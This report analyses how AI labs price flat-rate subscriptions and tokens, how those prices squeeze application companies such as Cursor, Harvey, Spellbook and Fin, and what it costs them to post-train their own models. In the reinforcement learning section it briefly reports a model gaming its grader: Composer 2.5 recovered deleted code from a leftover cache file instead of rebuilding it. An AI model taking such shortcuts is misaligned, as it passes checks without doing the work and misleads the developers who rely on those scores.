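A lab charges light and heavy users the same $200 fee, so the fair comparison is with a rival that has the same mix of customers. That rival would also collect the fee from people who barely use the product, so the comparison depends on average use per customer.

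Anthropic doesn't publish how much each subscriber uses or pays. Outsiders can't work it out either, because the company's filing omits the number of paying subscribers, according to GeekPark, a Chinese technology outlet.

When Anthropic announced weekly limits in July 2025, it estimated that they would affect fewer than 5% of subscribers (notice quoted in Willison, 2025). It also said that one user had consumed "tens of thousands" of dollars' worth on a $200 plan. Even if most subscribers use far less than the limit, the plan can still fail the test. With a ceiling of $8,000, a subscriber who used 3% of the allowance would cost a rival $240 in tokens, which is more than the plan's price.

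The best available evidence on the average is an estimate by Megalaa and colleagues that subscriptions bring in about 10% of Anthropic's revenue, while subscribers can use more than 40% of the computing that serves its models. Anthropic's filing gives a higher revenue share, 21%, perhaps partly because that figure includes seat fees from business and enterprise plans.

These shares allow a rough estimate for all subscriptions together. If subscribers use 40% of the computing, customers who pay by usage get the other 60% and provide 79% of the revenue. At the rate those customers pay, the subscribers' 40% would cost about 53% of Anthropic's revenue. Subscribers pay 21%, so a rival would pay about $2.50 for computing that subscribers get for $1.

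| Subscriptions' share of revenue | Rival's token bill per $1 of subscriptions | Anthropic's serving cost per $1 of subscriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 21% (Anthropic's filing) | $2.51 | $0.29 to $0.51 |
| 10% (SemiAnalysis) | $6.00 | $0.60 to $1.08 |

Both rows assume that subscribers use 40% of the computing. The last column uses the earlier range for Anthropic's cost of serving customers, 15 to 27 cents per dollar of revenue, and splits that cost in the same proportion.

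If the filing's revenue share is right, the average subscription covers the cost of serving it, but a rival charging the same price and paying the usage rate couldn't cover the cost of its tokens. The lab could sustain this price squeeze, at least until it has to pay for training and the rest of the business. If SemiAnalysis' revenue share is right, Anthropic might only just cover its serving costs.

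The weak point is the estimate that subscribers use 40% of the computing, which SemiAnalysis calls rough and takes from a financial model that it sells. A rival paying the average usage rate can't cover its token bill whenever subscribers' share of computing is larger than their share of revenue. If subscribers used 15% of the computing and paid 21% of the revenue, the rival could cover its bill. If they used 30%, it would still pay $1.61 for tokens for each dollar of its revenue.

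While computing is scarce, subscription plans also reduce Anthropic's revenue. If it had sold subscribers' share of the computing at the rate usage customers pay, it would have earned about $10.5 billion more in nine months, on revenue of $33.2 billion, though it probably couldn't have sold all of it at current prices. Megalaa and colleagues estimate that subscriptions lower Anthropic's revenue per megawatt of computing by about $36 million.

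So the labs must have another reason for selling the plans so cheaply. Megalaa and colleagues regard them as marketing. Anthropic's filing, as GeekPark describes it, supports that view because it attributes Claude's spread largely to developers and other professionals who first used it themselves and then persuaded their employers to buy it. An application company that lets its heaviest users leave may save money on tokens, but it also loses the people who choose software for their colleagues.

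### Discounts, limits and other replies

One defence of the plans is that they are bulk discounts. A subscriber pays in advance, often leaves part of the allowance unused, and accepts five-hour and weekly usage limits that the lab can change at any time. An API customer gets a more dependable service and can build it into a product.

Some discount is reasonable on those terms. If subscribers use 40% of the computing, their average discount is about 60%, close to the 50% discount for batch work. A heavy user who gets $2,485 of tokens for $200 has a 92% discount. An application company can't buy capped, interactive tokens for its own customers at the subscriber's rate, though a lab could offer them if the limits were the real reason for the low price.

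Rivals can also negotiate, but ordinary discounts are far too small for them to break even. Under Anthropic's earlier enterprise plans, API discounts typically ran from 10% to 15%, according to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers*. In the example with 600 million tokens, a 15% discount lowers the rival's bill from $492 to $418, but the rival would need 59% off to break even on tokens, before covering its other costs. The largest buyers may get much more than 15%, and application companies can lower their token costs by sending work to cheaper models.

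Lower API prices help rivals more broadly. Anthropic says in its IPO filing that Opus 5.5 cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5 (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). At the same time, Anthropic raised the Opus token limits in its plans by about 20% for Max and 50% for the $20 Pro plan. These increases were too small to offset the price cut, so a rival would have to pay less than before to match a fully used plan.

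The plans have become tighter in other ways. Anthropic introduced weekly limits in 2025. OpenAI's $200 plan used to offer about twice as much usage per dollar as its $100 plan, and the $100 plan about twice as much per dollar as the $20 plan when subscribers used Astra. Its $100, $200 and $500 plans now all offer the same number of tokens per dollar. Anthropic tells investors that it has changed usage limits before and may do so again, and that this can damage its reputation.

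But competition between the two labs pushes them to keep their plans generous. OpenAI has repeatedly reset its users' usage limits early, which helped Codex win customers, and Anthropic has several times abandoned planned cuts to its own plans after a public backlash. This hurts application companies even if neither lab was aiming at them. The squeeze began by mid-2025 and was still large in October 2026, several generations of models later, and that kind of persistence makes a cost gap decisive.

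Labs may change which models their subscriptions include. Tom's Hardware's *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis expects models at the level of Opus 4.8 to become profitable to serve at $20 a month, while the newest models may be available only by the token. Subscribers and application companies would then pay the same rate for the best model. The price squeeze on application companies would remain in products for which an older model is good enough, but cheap alternatives are also easiest to find for those products.

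### Who can use the cheap tokens

A lab's subscription puts an application company at a cost disadvantage only if subscribers have to use the lab's own product. If people can connect their Claude plan to another company's coding tool, that company doesn't need to buy tokens for them. It can charge for its software while Anthropic covers the cost of the tokens.

Parekh reports that in April 2026 Anthropic stopped heavy users of outside agents from running them on its flat-rate plans. It then announced that from 15 June, automated use and use through outside agents would draw on a separate monthly credit at API prices, while its own chat and coding programs would stay within the plan's normal limits. Willison paid $100 for a month of Claude Code. The same tokens through an outside tool at API prices would have cost him about $1,200, even if the tool itself had been free.

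Anthropic has an ordinary commercial reason to limit automated use. It said in a 2025 notice that some customers ran Claude Code around the clock and that a few were "very costly to support". Forrester also notes that scripts and automated agents can use far more than a person typing. But this reason would justify limiting automated use by any company's software, including Anthropic's own. A rule that treats outside agents differently from Anthropic's also protects Anthropic's product, whatever the rule's purpose.

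A lab can also refuse to sell directly to a rival. In June 2025 Anthropic did this to Windsurf, a coding tool that competed with Claude Code. According to Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), Windsurf got less than a week's notice before losing nearly all its direct capacity for the Claude 3.x models. It had some capacity through other hosts, but too little to meet demand. Windsurf also didn't get direct access to the Claude 4 models at launch, and its users could reach them only with their own API keys.

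Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said the company cut Windsurf's access to Claude mainly because of the news that OpenAI was buying Windsurf, and that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also mentioned limited computing power, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). A spokesman said Anthropic was giving priority to "sustainable partnerships".

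Anthropic's treatment of other companies fits that explanation. The American Bazaar (2025) reports that Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Cognition's agent Devin all seemed to have direct access to Claude 4 at launch, and all three competed with Claude Code. If Anthropic had wanted to remove competitors to its own product, Cursor would have been a more obvious target. The shortage of computing may explain why Anthropic had to ration access, but not why Windsurf lost it. OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf then fell through, and Cognition bought the company. By 16 July all of Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4.

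The episode still worried other customers. *AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路* (鲍, 2026) reports that Anthropic executives had privately assured Cursor that Claude Code was mostly a research project. By February 2026, Claude Code had annualized revenue of about $2.5 billion, some $500 million more than Cursor, whose managers already knew what had happened to Windsurf. A customer that depends on one supplier may have to pay for a second as a backup, even if the first never cuts it off.

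There is less evidence that labs keep their best models for their own products. Anthropic restricts Mythos 5.1, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.1 with different safeguards, to approved programmes in cybersecurity and the life sciences. This excludes ordinary Claude subscribers as well as most application companies. Anthropic included Fable 5 in subscriptions for only two weeks, after which subscribers had to pay by the token for a time, as API customers do. Anthropic also says that it sells developers the same building blocks it uses in its own applications.

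Application companies can retaliate too. Sacra, citing Forbes, says Spellbook moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market with Claude for Legal.

### Coding plans, chat plans and company contracts

The evidence of a squeeze is strongest for coding agents that the labs sell by flat subscription to individuals and small firms. Measured allowances, Willison's bills and SemiAnalysis' estimate of the average all point to a squeeze by Anthropic. For OpenAI, the ceilings and Willison's Codex use show a squeeze at heavy use, but the average is less clear. Megalaa and colleagues say that subscriptions make up a larger share of OpenAI's revenue than of Anthropic's. If subscribers used the same share of computing at both labs, this would make the test easier for OpenAI to pass.

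Rivals are much less exposed in simple chat. If a person on a $20 plan asks 20 questions a day, and the model reads 2,000 tokens and writes 500 for each, the tokens cost 0.9 cents per question at Claude Sonnet 5.5's API prices, or $5.40 a month. That leaves a rival $14.60 for everything else. The margin disappears once the person hands over whole tasks. Rijo reports that Claude Enterprise users who don't write code spend less than $75 a month on average. If the average is close to $75, a subscriber who worked like them would cost a rival more in tokens than a $20 plan brings in, and would leave little more than $25 of a $100 plan.

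Large companies mostly pay by usage now. Anthropic used to charge them a fixed $40 or $200 a month per user. Forrester says this worked only if most people used a small part of what they had paid for, and that agents made this untrue. Anthropic replaced the fixed fee with a smaller seat fee plus a charge for every token. Its self-service enterprise plan now starts at $20 per seat, with usage billed at API rates.

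Under such a contract, a programmer who uses $300 of tokens costs the employer $320. A rival that bought the same tokens at list price and matched the total would have $20 to pay for its software, sales and support, or $65 if it got a 15% discount on the tokens. The lab no longer sells the tokens below the rival's price, so to survive, the rival must run the rest of its product for the seat fee or persuade the customer to pay more. GeekPark reports that, among Enterprise users with Claude Code, the top 5% spend about 20 times as much as users who don't use Claude Code, or up to $1,500 a month. A rival charging a flat $200 a month would have to absorb most of that bill, whereas under a usage contract the employer pays it, whichever company's product the programmer uses.

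## What application companies pay and what they keep

An application company that charges a flat fee has to cover the extra cost of serving its heaviest customers. This lowers its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of delivering the product. Wing uses a benchmark of 75% to 80% for conventional software companies. Several of the best-known AI application companies have had far lower margins, and some have spent more on delivering their product than they earned from it.

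### Reported margins

The public figures are all unaudited. For Cursor, the start-up newsletter Newcomer spoke to people who knew the company's numbers, The Information reported a later quarter, and Sacra gave an estimate for April 2026. Wing, a venture firm, collected the figures for Perplexity, Replit and Windsurf from press reports. Harvey's figures come from Constantin's account of what an anonymous source told Bloomberg.

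| Company and product | Period | Reported gross margin | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, search | 2024 | Computing and models cost 164% of revenue | Press, collected by Wing |
| Replit, app building | – | Between −14% and 36% | Press, collected by Wing |
| Windsurf, coding | – | "Very negative" | TechCrunch, cited by Wing |
| Cursor, coding | 2025 | Negative | Newcomer |
| Cursor, coding | Quarter to January 2026 | −23% | The Information |
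| Cursor, coding | April 2026 | Slightly above zero | Sacra |
| Harvey, legal | January 2026 | About 50% | Bloomberg's source |
| Harvey, legal | June 2026 | About −50% | Bloomberg's source |
| Harvey, legal | After August 2026 | Positive | Bloomberg's source |

Free users make some of these figures hard to compare. Perplexity's figure seems to cover all its spending on computing and models, which would include free searches. Harvey sells to law firms under contract, so free users probably have little effect on its figure. The Information reports that some start-ups, such as Cursor, book part of their token bill as marketing.

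Whether a company counts free use as a cost of revenue or as marketing can change the sign of its gross margin. Suppose a company has $100 of revenue and spends $90 on tokens for paying customers and $33 on tokens for people trying the product. Its gross margin is −23% if it counts both and 10% if it books the free use as marketing, though its total loss is the same either way. Counting free use, Cursor's gross margin in the quarter to January may therefore have been worse than −23%.

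A low gross margin isn't always a sign of trouble. Sarah Wang of a16z calls a very high one an "orange flag" in an AI application, because it suggests that customers hardly use the AI. Her firm invests in such companies, many of which have low margins. An application company may also spend less of its revenue on operating costs than a conventional software company does. Lovable, which builds apps from written descriptions, had $400 million of annualized revenue and 146 employees in February 2026, according to Wing. If each employee cost $300,000 a year, payroll would take 11% of revenue. Such a company could spend half its revenue on tokens and still make money, unlike a conventional software company with a large sales force.

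Replit's range is more worrying. A company whose costs vary that much can't plan far ahead and has a strong reason to shop around for tokens. Parekh reports that Replit has since taken large discounts from OpenAI.

### Cursor's losses and its main supplier

Anysphere was founded in 2022 and released its code editor, Cursor, in March 2023. The company had $100 million of annualized revenue at the beginning of 2025. According to 鲍, it took in about $770 million in the financial year that ended in January 2026, 24 times as much as the year before.

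Cursor owed its suppliers more as it grew. Newcomer's sources said the biggest losses came from a minority of individual developers whose very heavy use of their subscriptions left Cursor with large bills from Anthropic. Corporate contracts did much better because they combined a per-seat fee with a usage charge. Cursor had around 150 employees at the time and burned little cash despite the losses.

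Cursor's share of Anthropic's revenue is less clear. 鲍 cites an employee who knew the figures as saying that Cursor's API calls once provided about 40% to 50% of it. That doesn't fit the two companies' revenues. By Wing's figures, Anthropic had about $1 billion of annualized revenue at the start of 2025, so 40% would have been $400 million, or four times Cursor's total revenue at the time. For all of 2025, 40% would have been $1.8 billion, more than twice Cursor's revenue over nearly the same period. The employee may have meant API sales only, or a single good month. Cursor was certainly a very large customer, and an employee quoted by 鲍 said each company knew that it needed the other.

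*The Quiet, Galactic Ambitions of Cursor CEO Michael Truell* (Business Insider, 2026) reports that Anthropic assured Cursor that Claude Code was mostly a research effort, citing one person familiar with the discussions. Bloomberg first reported that Claude Code had passed Cursor in annualized revenue by February 2026. By then, developers were posting that they had cancelled Cursor and switched to Claude Code. The Decoder reports that Claude Code also overtook Microsoft's GitHub Copilot.

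On 5 January Truell called a meeting that one employee described as an "emergency". He told the staff that Cursor had to build its own model and that they should cancel unnecessary meetings. Cursor already had a first version of a model called Composer and put most of its effort into improving it.

Cursor kept growing after Claude Code overtook it. Its annualized revenue was about $1 billion in November 2025, $2 billion at the beginning of March and $2.7 billion about a month later. Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* puts it at $4 billion by the time of the sale. Demand for coding tools was growing fast enough for both products to gain customers. Some of Cursor's growth probably also came from existing customers using more tokens, which raised both its revenue and its costs.

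Cursor's gross margin also recovered. Each dollar of revenue had cost it $1.23, so it needed to cut costs by 19% to bring its gross margin up to zero. Wing reports that Composer handles the 80% of requests that don't need a frontier model. These requests are easier, so they must account for much less than 80% of the bill. But if they accounted for 40%, and Composer handled them at half the price, the total would fall by 20%, which is enough.

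Sacra adds that Cursor made money on large corporate accounts in April but still lost money on individual ones. Large companies provided about 60% of Cursor's revenue. If Cursor broke even overall and kept 20% of what large companies paid, it lost 30 cents on each dollar from other customers. Cursor's margin at the time of the sale is less certain, because Sacra's piece on the acquisition gives a gross margin of about −20%, close to the January figure.

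### The sale to SpaceX

Training a strong model takes far more computing power than Cursor had, and 鲍 says Cursor had repeatedly struggled to raise money. SpaceX had the computers and had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which spent $12.7 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025 and took in $3.2 billion, mostly from the social network X. xAI's Grok models had won little business from companies.

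SpaceX and Cursor announced a partnership on 21 April 2026 that gave SpaceX the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion. Early reports said SpaceX would pay $10 billion if it didn't buy. SpaceX's filing, as 鲍 describes it, breaks that into a $1.5 billion termination fee and $8.5 billion of free computing, which Cursor would receive whichever side backed out. The computing alone was worth 11 times Cursor's revenue in its last financial year. The deal gave Cursor the means to train models even if it stayed independent.

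SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed its shares in June, and days later it agreed to go ahead with buying the AI coding assistant Cursor for $60 billion (CBS News, *SpaceX to buy AI coding assistant Cursor for $60 billion*). The binding agreement was to pay entirely in shares (Dina, 2026, *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*). The merger took effect on 14 August (Nordqvist, 2026, *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*).

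The $60 billion price for Cursor was about 15 times its annualized revenue. Investors had valued the company at under $3 billion at the start of 2025, and Fortune (2026) reported a valuation of $29.3 billion in March, when 67% of the Fortune 500 used the product. Paying in shares made the purchase easier for SpaceX, whose market value had doubled since April. The price was about 5% of SpaceX's value when it got the option to buy Cursor and about 2% by the time Sacra wrote.

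SpaceX also wanted Cursor's records of how programmers edit code and which suggestions they accept. Musk had said that recent versions of Grok improved markedly after training on a large amount of Cursor data. Such records are worth more to a buyer that trains models than to a company that only resells tokens, so the price isn't a good measure of Cursor's value as an independent business.

The Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体's *Cursor做到600亿美元，还是没逃出模型厂的手掌心* reads the sale as a warning to other application companies that fast growth doesn't guarantee independence. It argues that Cursor had done nearly everything right, including training its own model, which improved its costs but left it just as dependent on the companies that make the strongest models. The argument is strongest for coding, where every large lab wants its own product. It is weaker as a general rule, because the offer was worth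 twice Cursor's last valuation, which gave its founders and investors another, simpler reason to sell.

After its sale to SpaceX, Cursor lost one model supplier and kept another. On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying Cursor. It proposed 12 November as the end date and said it would not give Cursor new models in the meantime. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because Musk's companies had broken them before. Its contract let it cancel only for a limited time after a change of owner. According to The Information, Cursor responded that OpenAI's models were a tiny part of its business.

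State of AI's *OpenAI Cut Cursor Off Over Musk* (2026) reports that Anthropic kept supplying Cursor and was adding capacity for it, although Anthropic's own terms gave it broader grounds to stop. Anthropic rents computing from SpaceX, so each company now depends on the other. An independent application company has no such leverage over its supplier. Quinn Slack, who runs the coding start-up Amp and has long bought from Anthropic, said in The Decoder that he feared that if one lab won the race, it could "push around and stomp their customers".

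### Renewals at five times the price

Cursor had moved most customers to usage-based billing in 2025, and large customers' annual contracts came up for renewal in the summer of 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond*, relays The Information's report that the drug company Sanofi and the security company Druva each faced a price about five times higher than the year before. Sanofi's chief digital officer, Emmanuel Frenehard, said he might not renew because "I get a better deal with Claude Code."

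An IT consulting firm with 800 licences provides the most detail:

| | Per year | Per licence, per month |
|---|---|---|
| Contract to May 2026 | about $200,000 | $21 |
| Cursor's first offer, for the same usage | about $1.5 million | $156 |
| What the firm agreed to pay | $250,000 | $26 |

If Cursor's first offer of $1.5 million reflected the customer's usage at its new rates, the old $200,000 contract had covered 13% of that usage. Even if tokens made up only a third of the $1.5 million, Cursor had spent $500,000 to serve a customer that paid $200,000. That suggests some corporate contracts also lost money, although the corporate accounts were profitable as a group. Cursor settled for $250,000, which suggests it preferred a poor contract to losing the customer.

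The same firm expects to pay Anthropic at least $10 million this year, up from almost nothing in 2025. That is 40 times its new contract with Cursor. So the firm was willing to pay usage prices to a lab, and it wasn't simply looking for the cheapest coding tool. Claude Code may have been doing work that Cursor wasn't, for more people, or managers may have found a large bill easier to justify from the model's maker than from a reseller.

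Frenehard complained about price, where labs are in a strong position. Large companies can buy the same tokens from Anthropic at its API rates, so Cursor can't charge much more for them.

Constantin reports that some companies replaced both Cursor and Claude Code with free, open-source harnesses (the software around a model that gives it files, tools and instructions) and cut their bills by as much as 97%. Savings that large presumably depend on using cheaper models too. A lab could match a 97% cut by selling its own tokens at cost only if its serving margin were at least 97%, so Claude Code faces the same price pressure that hurt Cursor.

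### Legal software

In February 2026 Anthropic released legal tools that could review contracts, among other things. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sends Legal Tech Market Warning With New AI Tool* (2026) described the release as a warning to any vendor whose product was little more than a wrapper around an AI model. Spellbook looked vulnerable because it ran mostly on Anthropic's Claude.

Spellbook's chief executive, Stevenson, told Asplund that the company was booking about 200 demonstrations a week with lawyers in December and 450 a week two months later, after the publicity for Claude for Legal. He said something similar had happened when ChatGPT came out. He compared the labs' products to "gateway drugs" because lawyers try them first and then look for something more specialised.

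Demonstrations don't always lead to sales, and a company seeking publicity has reason to report favorable numbers. But other figures also suggest growth. In December, before the legal tools appeared, existing customers were paying Spellbook 30% more in total than a year earlier. It had about 4,000 customers when Stevenson gave the interview and 5,000 by the time of Anthropic's later case study, *Spellbook runs 530,000 contract reviews a month with Claude*. None of these figures shows whether Spellbook makes money.

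Stevenson explained that lawyers won't leave Microsoft Word, so Spellbook put its reviewer inside it. Word's formatting rules run to more than 5,000 pages, and lawyers stop using a product that damages a document's numbering or layout. Spellbook also compares a clause with the market norm, and Stevenson thought it would never make sense for Claude to do that.

The first of these advantages disappeared before the end of the year. By November, Spellbook's own guide for lawyers, *Why Lawyers are Switching to Claude AI* (Pajkovic, 2026), reported that Claude could edit inside Word with tracked changes, and that a Claude seat cost a fraction of the price of one for specialised legal software. Pajkovic says Claude still lacks the market data and a live link to a service that checks whether a case is still good law. Spellbook now has fewer extras to sell against a cheaper competitor.

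Spellbook moved much of its model spending to OpenAI only months after Anthropic had been advertising Spellbook as a customer. Sacra dates the move to a Forbes report in November.

If the software goes over a contract and the client's rules ten times, a review might read 500,000 tokens, 80% of them from the cache, and write 10,000. That would cost 78 cents on Opus 5.5. The 530,000 reviews would then cost about $413,000 a month, or $83 for each of 5,000 customers. That is 8% of the price for a customer paying $1,000 a month and 41% for a small firm paying $200. If a review replaces ten hours of a lawyer's time, the company can easily charge the higher price, provided that Claude doesn't do the same review for less.

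Harvey sells to bigger firms. OpenAI was its first investor, and nearly half of the 100 highest-grossing American law firms use Harvey, according to Briefly's *Inside the battle in legal tech to 'OpenAI-proof' its business*. Its gross margin fell sharply in the first half of 2026 while it was adding customers, and the figures above show roughly why.

| Harvey | January 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
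| Annualized revenue | about $190 million | about $300 million |
| Revenue per month | $15.8 million | $25 million |
| Gross margin | 50% | −50% |
| Cost of revenue per month | $7.9 million | $37.5 million |
| Tokens per month | 1 trillion | 12 to 13 trillion |
| Revenue per million tokens | $15.80 | about $2 |
| Cost per million tokens | $7.90 | about $3 |

The calculation treats the whole cost of revenue as tokens, and June's token count is a forecast by Harvey's chief executive, so the last two rows are only approximate. They still show that Harvey paid much less per token in June than in January, by about 60%. But its customers used 12 times as many tokens and paid only 58% more, because Harvey's prices hardly rose with use, so its costs grew faster than its revenue.

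By June 2025, Harvey had given up its own legal model because general models had caught up with it, according to Sacra's *Legal AI Moat Shifts to Workflow*. A year later, Harvey's token bill was large enough that the company trained another one.

### What a resolved support case costs

Customer support is the easiest business in which to compare token costs with the price. Fin charges 99 cents for each case its agent resolves and nothing for the rest. The number of tokens used per case isn't public, so this example uses invented but plausible numbers. An agent makes ten model calls per case to search the help pages, draft replies and check them. Each call uses 8,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens, for a total of 80,000 input tokens and 3,000 output tokens per case.

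The seller also pays for the tokens used on cases its agent fails to resolve. If the agent resolves 68% of cases, the starting rate Fin reported for one large customer, the price of each resolved case has to cover the token costs of about 1.5 cases.

| | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens for one case, without caching | 19 cents | 38 cents |
| Tokens for one case, 75% of reading from the cache | 8.6 cents | 17.2 cents |
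| Tokens per resolved case, without caching | 28 cents | 56 cents |
| Tokens per resolved case, with caching | 12.6 cents | 25.3 cents |
| Share of the 99-cent price, with caching | 13% | 26% |

Caching cuts the token bill by more than half. It raises the share of the price that the company keeps after paying for tokens from 72% to 87% on Sonnet and from 44% to 74% on Opus. Published accounts don't isolate caching's effect on any one application company, but for an agent that keeps rereading the same instructions and help pages, it may well matter more than the choice of lab.

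A lab with a 70% serving margin could resolve the same case on Sonnet for about 4 cents of computing, giving it a cost advantage of 9% of the 99-cent price. The support company needs to be only slightly better at something else, such as connecting to a client's refund system, to keep selling at that price. With Opus and no caching, the lab's advantage would be about 39% of the price, which is much harder to make up.

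Charging by outcome also earns a seller more when its product improves. Fin's own model raised that customer's resolution rate from 68% to 75%, which would have increased revenue on 100 cases from $67.32 to $74.25. If the tokens cost $8.60 both before and after, as in the cached Sonnet example, the amount left after paying for them would rise by 12%. A seller that charges per seat would earn nothing extra from the same improvement until the contract came up for renewal.

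The risk is that cases get longer. If the agent investigated each complaint in more depth and used five times as many tokens, the cost on Sonnet would rise to 64% of the price. Wing emphasizes the opposite possibility, that tokens get cheaper and sellers like Fin and Sierra keep the saving. They can keep it only until a competitor offers a lower price per case. Labs may be among those competitors, since The Information reported in August that OpenAI had begun to let some customers pay only when the AI works. The Information expected the arrangement to get messy, presumably because buyer and seller have to agree on what counts as a success.

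### Sending easy work to cheaper models

Routing means choosing a model for each request, so that an expensive one handles only the work that needs it. Wing reports that Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, cut its AI cost per unit to about a third in two years this way. A company could get that result by moving the work behind 80% of its spending to models that cost a sixth as much. The other 20%, for work that still needs the expensive models, would make up three-fifths of the new bill, and further savings would have to come from there.

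AI is one feature of Notion's larger product, so the effect on its overall margin was probably smaller. Cursor is the clearer example because its whole product runs on models. If Sacra's April estimate is right, routing and Composer raised Cursor's margin from −23% to slightly above zero in about three months.

Customers notice when a cheaper model does worse. Spellbook uses about 15 model set-ups for contract review alone, from Opus 5 on the hardest parts to Sonnet 4.6 where speed matters more. It once ran its main review on Sonnet 4.6 but switched to Opus 4.6 after customers complained that they had to run a review three or four times to find everything. At current prices Opus costs twice as much as Sonnet, so running a review three times on Sonnet costs more than running it once on Opus. Spellbook now runs the same review ten times on a candidate model and measures how consistently it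 flags the same problems.

In July Cursor began selling routing as a feature. Simplify, a jobs site that summarises company announcements, says routing saved three large customers 30% to 50% compared with using Opus 4.8 for everything. If Cursor kept 5% of each bill, cutting a $100 bill to $60 would reduce its share from $5 to $3. Routing therefore helps a company that bills by usage only if it earns more on the cheaper model, which gives Cursor another reason to have its own model.

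Other companies can also route work to cheaper models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Customers Switch to Cheaper Models Ahead of IPO* (2026) describes Anthropic's customers replacing its most powerful model with cheaper ones. A company that can do this itself has less need to pay an application company for it.

Unlike the other methods, usage-based prices move the cost to the customer instead of reducing it. They are the main reason Cursor's corporate accounts made money while its individual subscribers did not. They also let customers see exactly how much the tokens cost, which led to the summer's renewals. A company that bills by usage competes with the lab's own prices, while one that bills by outcome competes with the cost of having a person do the work.

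### Losing money and losing customers

An application company can run into trouble because it pays too much for tokens or because a lab has made a better product. The two problems look alike from outside, but cheaper tokens fix only the first, because they don't win back customers who prefer the lab's product.

Harvey's crisis was a cost problem. Its revenue grew by more than half while its margin collapsed, and the margin recovered once it had a cheaper model for much of the work. Perplexity's 2024 figure also looks like a cost problem, made worse by free users.

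Windsurf had very negative margins, and it lost most of its access to Claude while negotiating a sale to OpenAI that later failed. Google then paid about $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology and hired its chief executive and some of its researchers, according to 钛媒体, and Cognition bought what remained. Losing access to Claude hurt the product, whatever Windsurf was paying per token. The Information describes Cognition as growing quickly and burning a lot of cash, so it may not have escaped the cost problem either.

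Cursor had both problems, with different customers. The cost problem was with individual developers, who used more than they paid for. Cursor could not charge them more while Anthropic and OpenAI sold far more usage for the same monthly fee. A cheaper model was the right answer to this price squeeze. Some of the developers who cancelled may have preferred Claude Code, which people can run in a terminal without changing editors. The consulting firm's $10 million bill suggests the same preference among companies, since a customer that wanted only to save money would not have spent so much.

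Spellbook had no reported crisis of either kind by November 2026, although a lab was selling a cheaper product in its market. If Pajkovic is right that lawyers are switching to Claude because it now works inside Word and costs less, the first signs at Spellbook will be fewer renewals and fewer sales from those 450 weekly demonstrations.

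## Post-training: what smaller companies can afford

Cursor and Harvey both had token bills they couldn't pass on to their customers, so both trained their own models. Each started from one of Moonshot's open-weight models and paid only for the extra training needed to specialize it for one field. Whether other application companies can do the same depends on what that training costs and how long the resulting model stays useful.

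### From an open model to a specialist

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the fullest account of the steps. Cursor first compared open-weight models on their programming knowledge, how well they predicted the code in Cursor's own files, how well they kept track of a program's state and how efficiently they would run. It chose Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token. Choosing a base model takes little computing, but a company needs tests that resemble its own work.

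Cursor then continued the pre-training, teaching the model to predict the next token on a large collection of text that was mostly code. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model picks up software libraries and common patterns at this stage. To test whether the stage was worth paying for, Cursor gave a smaller model three different amounts of it and then put each version through the same later training. The versions that predicted code better also performed better after the later training. Cassano described the main run as close to pre-training scale, so a company needs an enormous amount of text in its field to do the same. Programmers publish far more of their work than law firms and insurers, which publish very little.

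The next stage is fine-tuning on examples, in which the model learns to imitate good answers to tasks. Cursor kept this stage short. Fine-tuning needs experts more than chips. Qian and colleagues cite CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters' legal assistant, for which lawyers, other specialists and engineers spent six months refining about 30,000 legal questions. If each question took a lawyer 20 minutes at $150 an hour, the set would have cost $1.5 million.

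In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, receives a score, and has its weights adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Cursor ran these attempts in copies of its own product, with the same tools that its customers' agents use. For coding tasks, software can do much of the grading. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes one method, in which an agent removes a feature from a working program, the model has to rebuild it, and the program's own tests check the result. The scoring needs monitoring because models find ways to score well without doing the task as intended. Composer 2.5 once recovered a deleted piece of code from a leftover cache file instead of working it out.

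Legal work has no such tests. Harvey built about 1,750 fictional client matters for its model, Tenet. Each had a set of documents, a short request from a fictional partner and an average of 50 pass-or-fail criteria, which another open-weight model, Kimi 2.6, used to grade the work. The Next Web's *Harvey's first in-house model for legal work is here* reports that Harvey hired lawyers, some of them through the data companies Mercor and Snorkel, to invent the disputes and grade how well models reasoned through them. Harvey used no customer data, and it skipped continued pre-training and went straight to reinforcement learning.

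The remaining expense is the infrastructure that runs thousands of attempts at once. Each of Cursor's attempts needed its own virtual computer, and each cluster could start more than 500 of them a second. Cursor already had this system because its customers' cloud agents run on it. It rented the rest from Fireworks, which ran the model during reinforcement learning. Cassano said Cursor could have built that part too but preferred to have its engineers work on training. Cursor also did not buy ready-made training tasks, because public code repositories supplied enough.

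### What the training costs

Training Tenet took about 150 Nvidia B300 chips for two months, or roughly 220,000 chip-hours. At $6 per chip-hour, the computing would have cost $1.3 million. That rate is two and a half times SemiAnalysis's figure for the hourly cost of owning a chip in Nvidia's GB300 rack. Harvey was spending about $1.3 million every day in June to serve its customers. Harvey kept the computing cheap by using LoRA, which leaves the base model's weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of adjustments to them. The $1.3 million training cost doesn't include the lawyers, the researchers, any failed attempts or Fireworks' fee.

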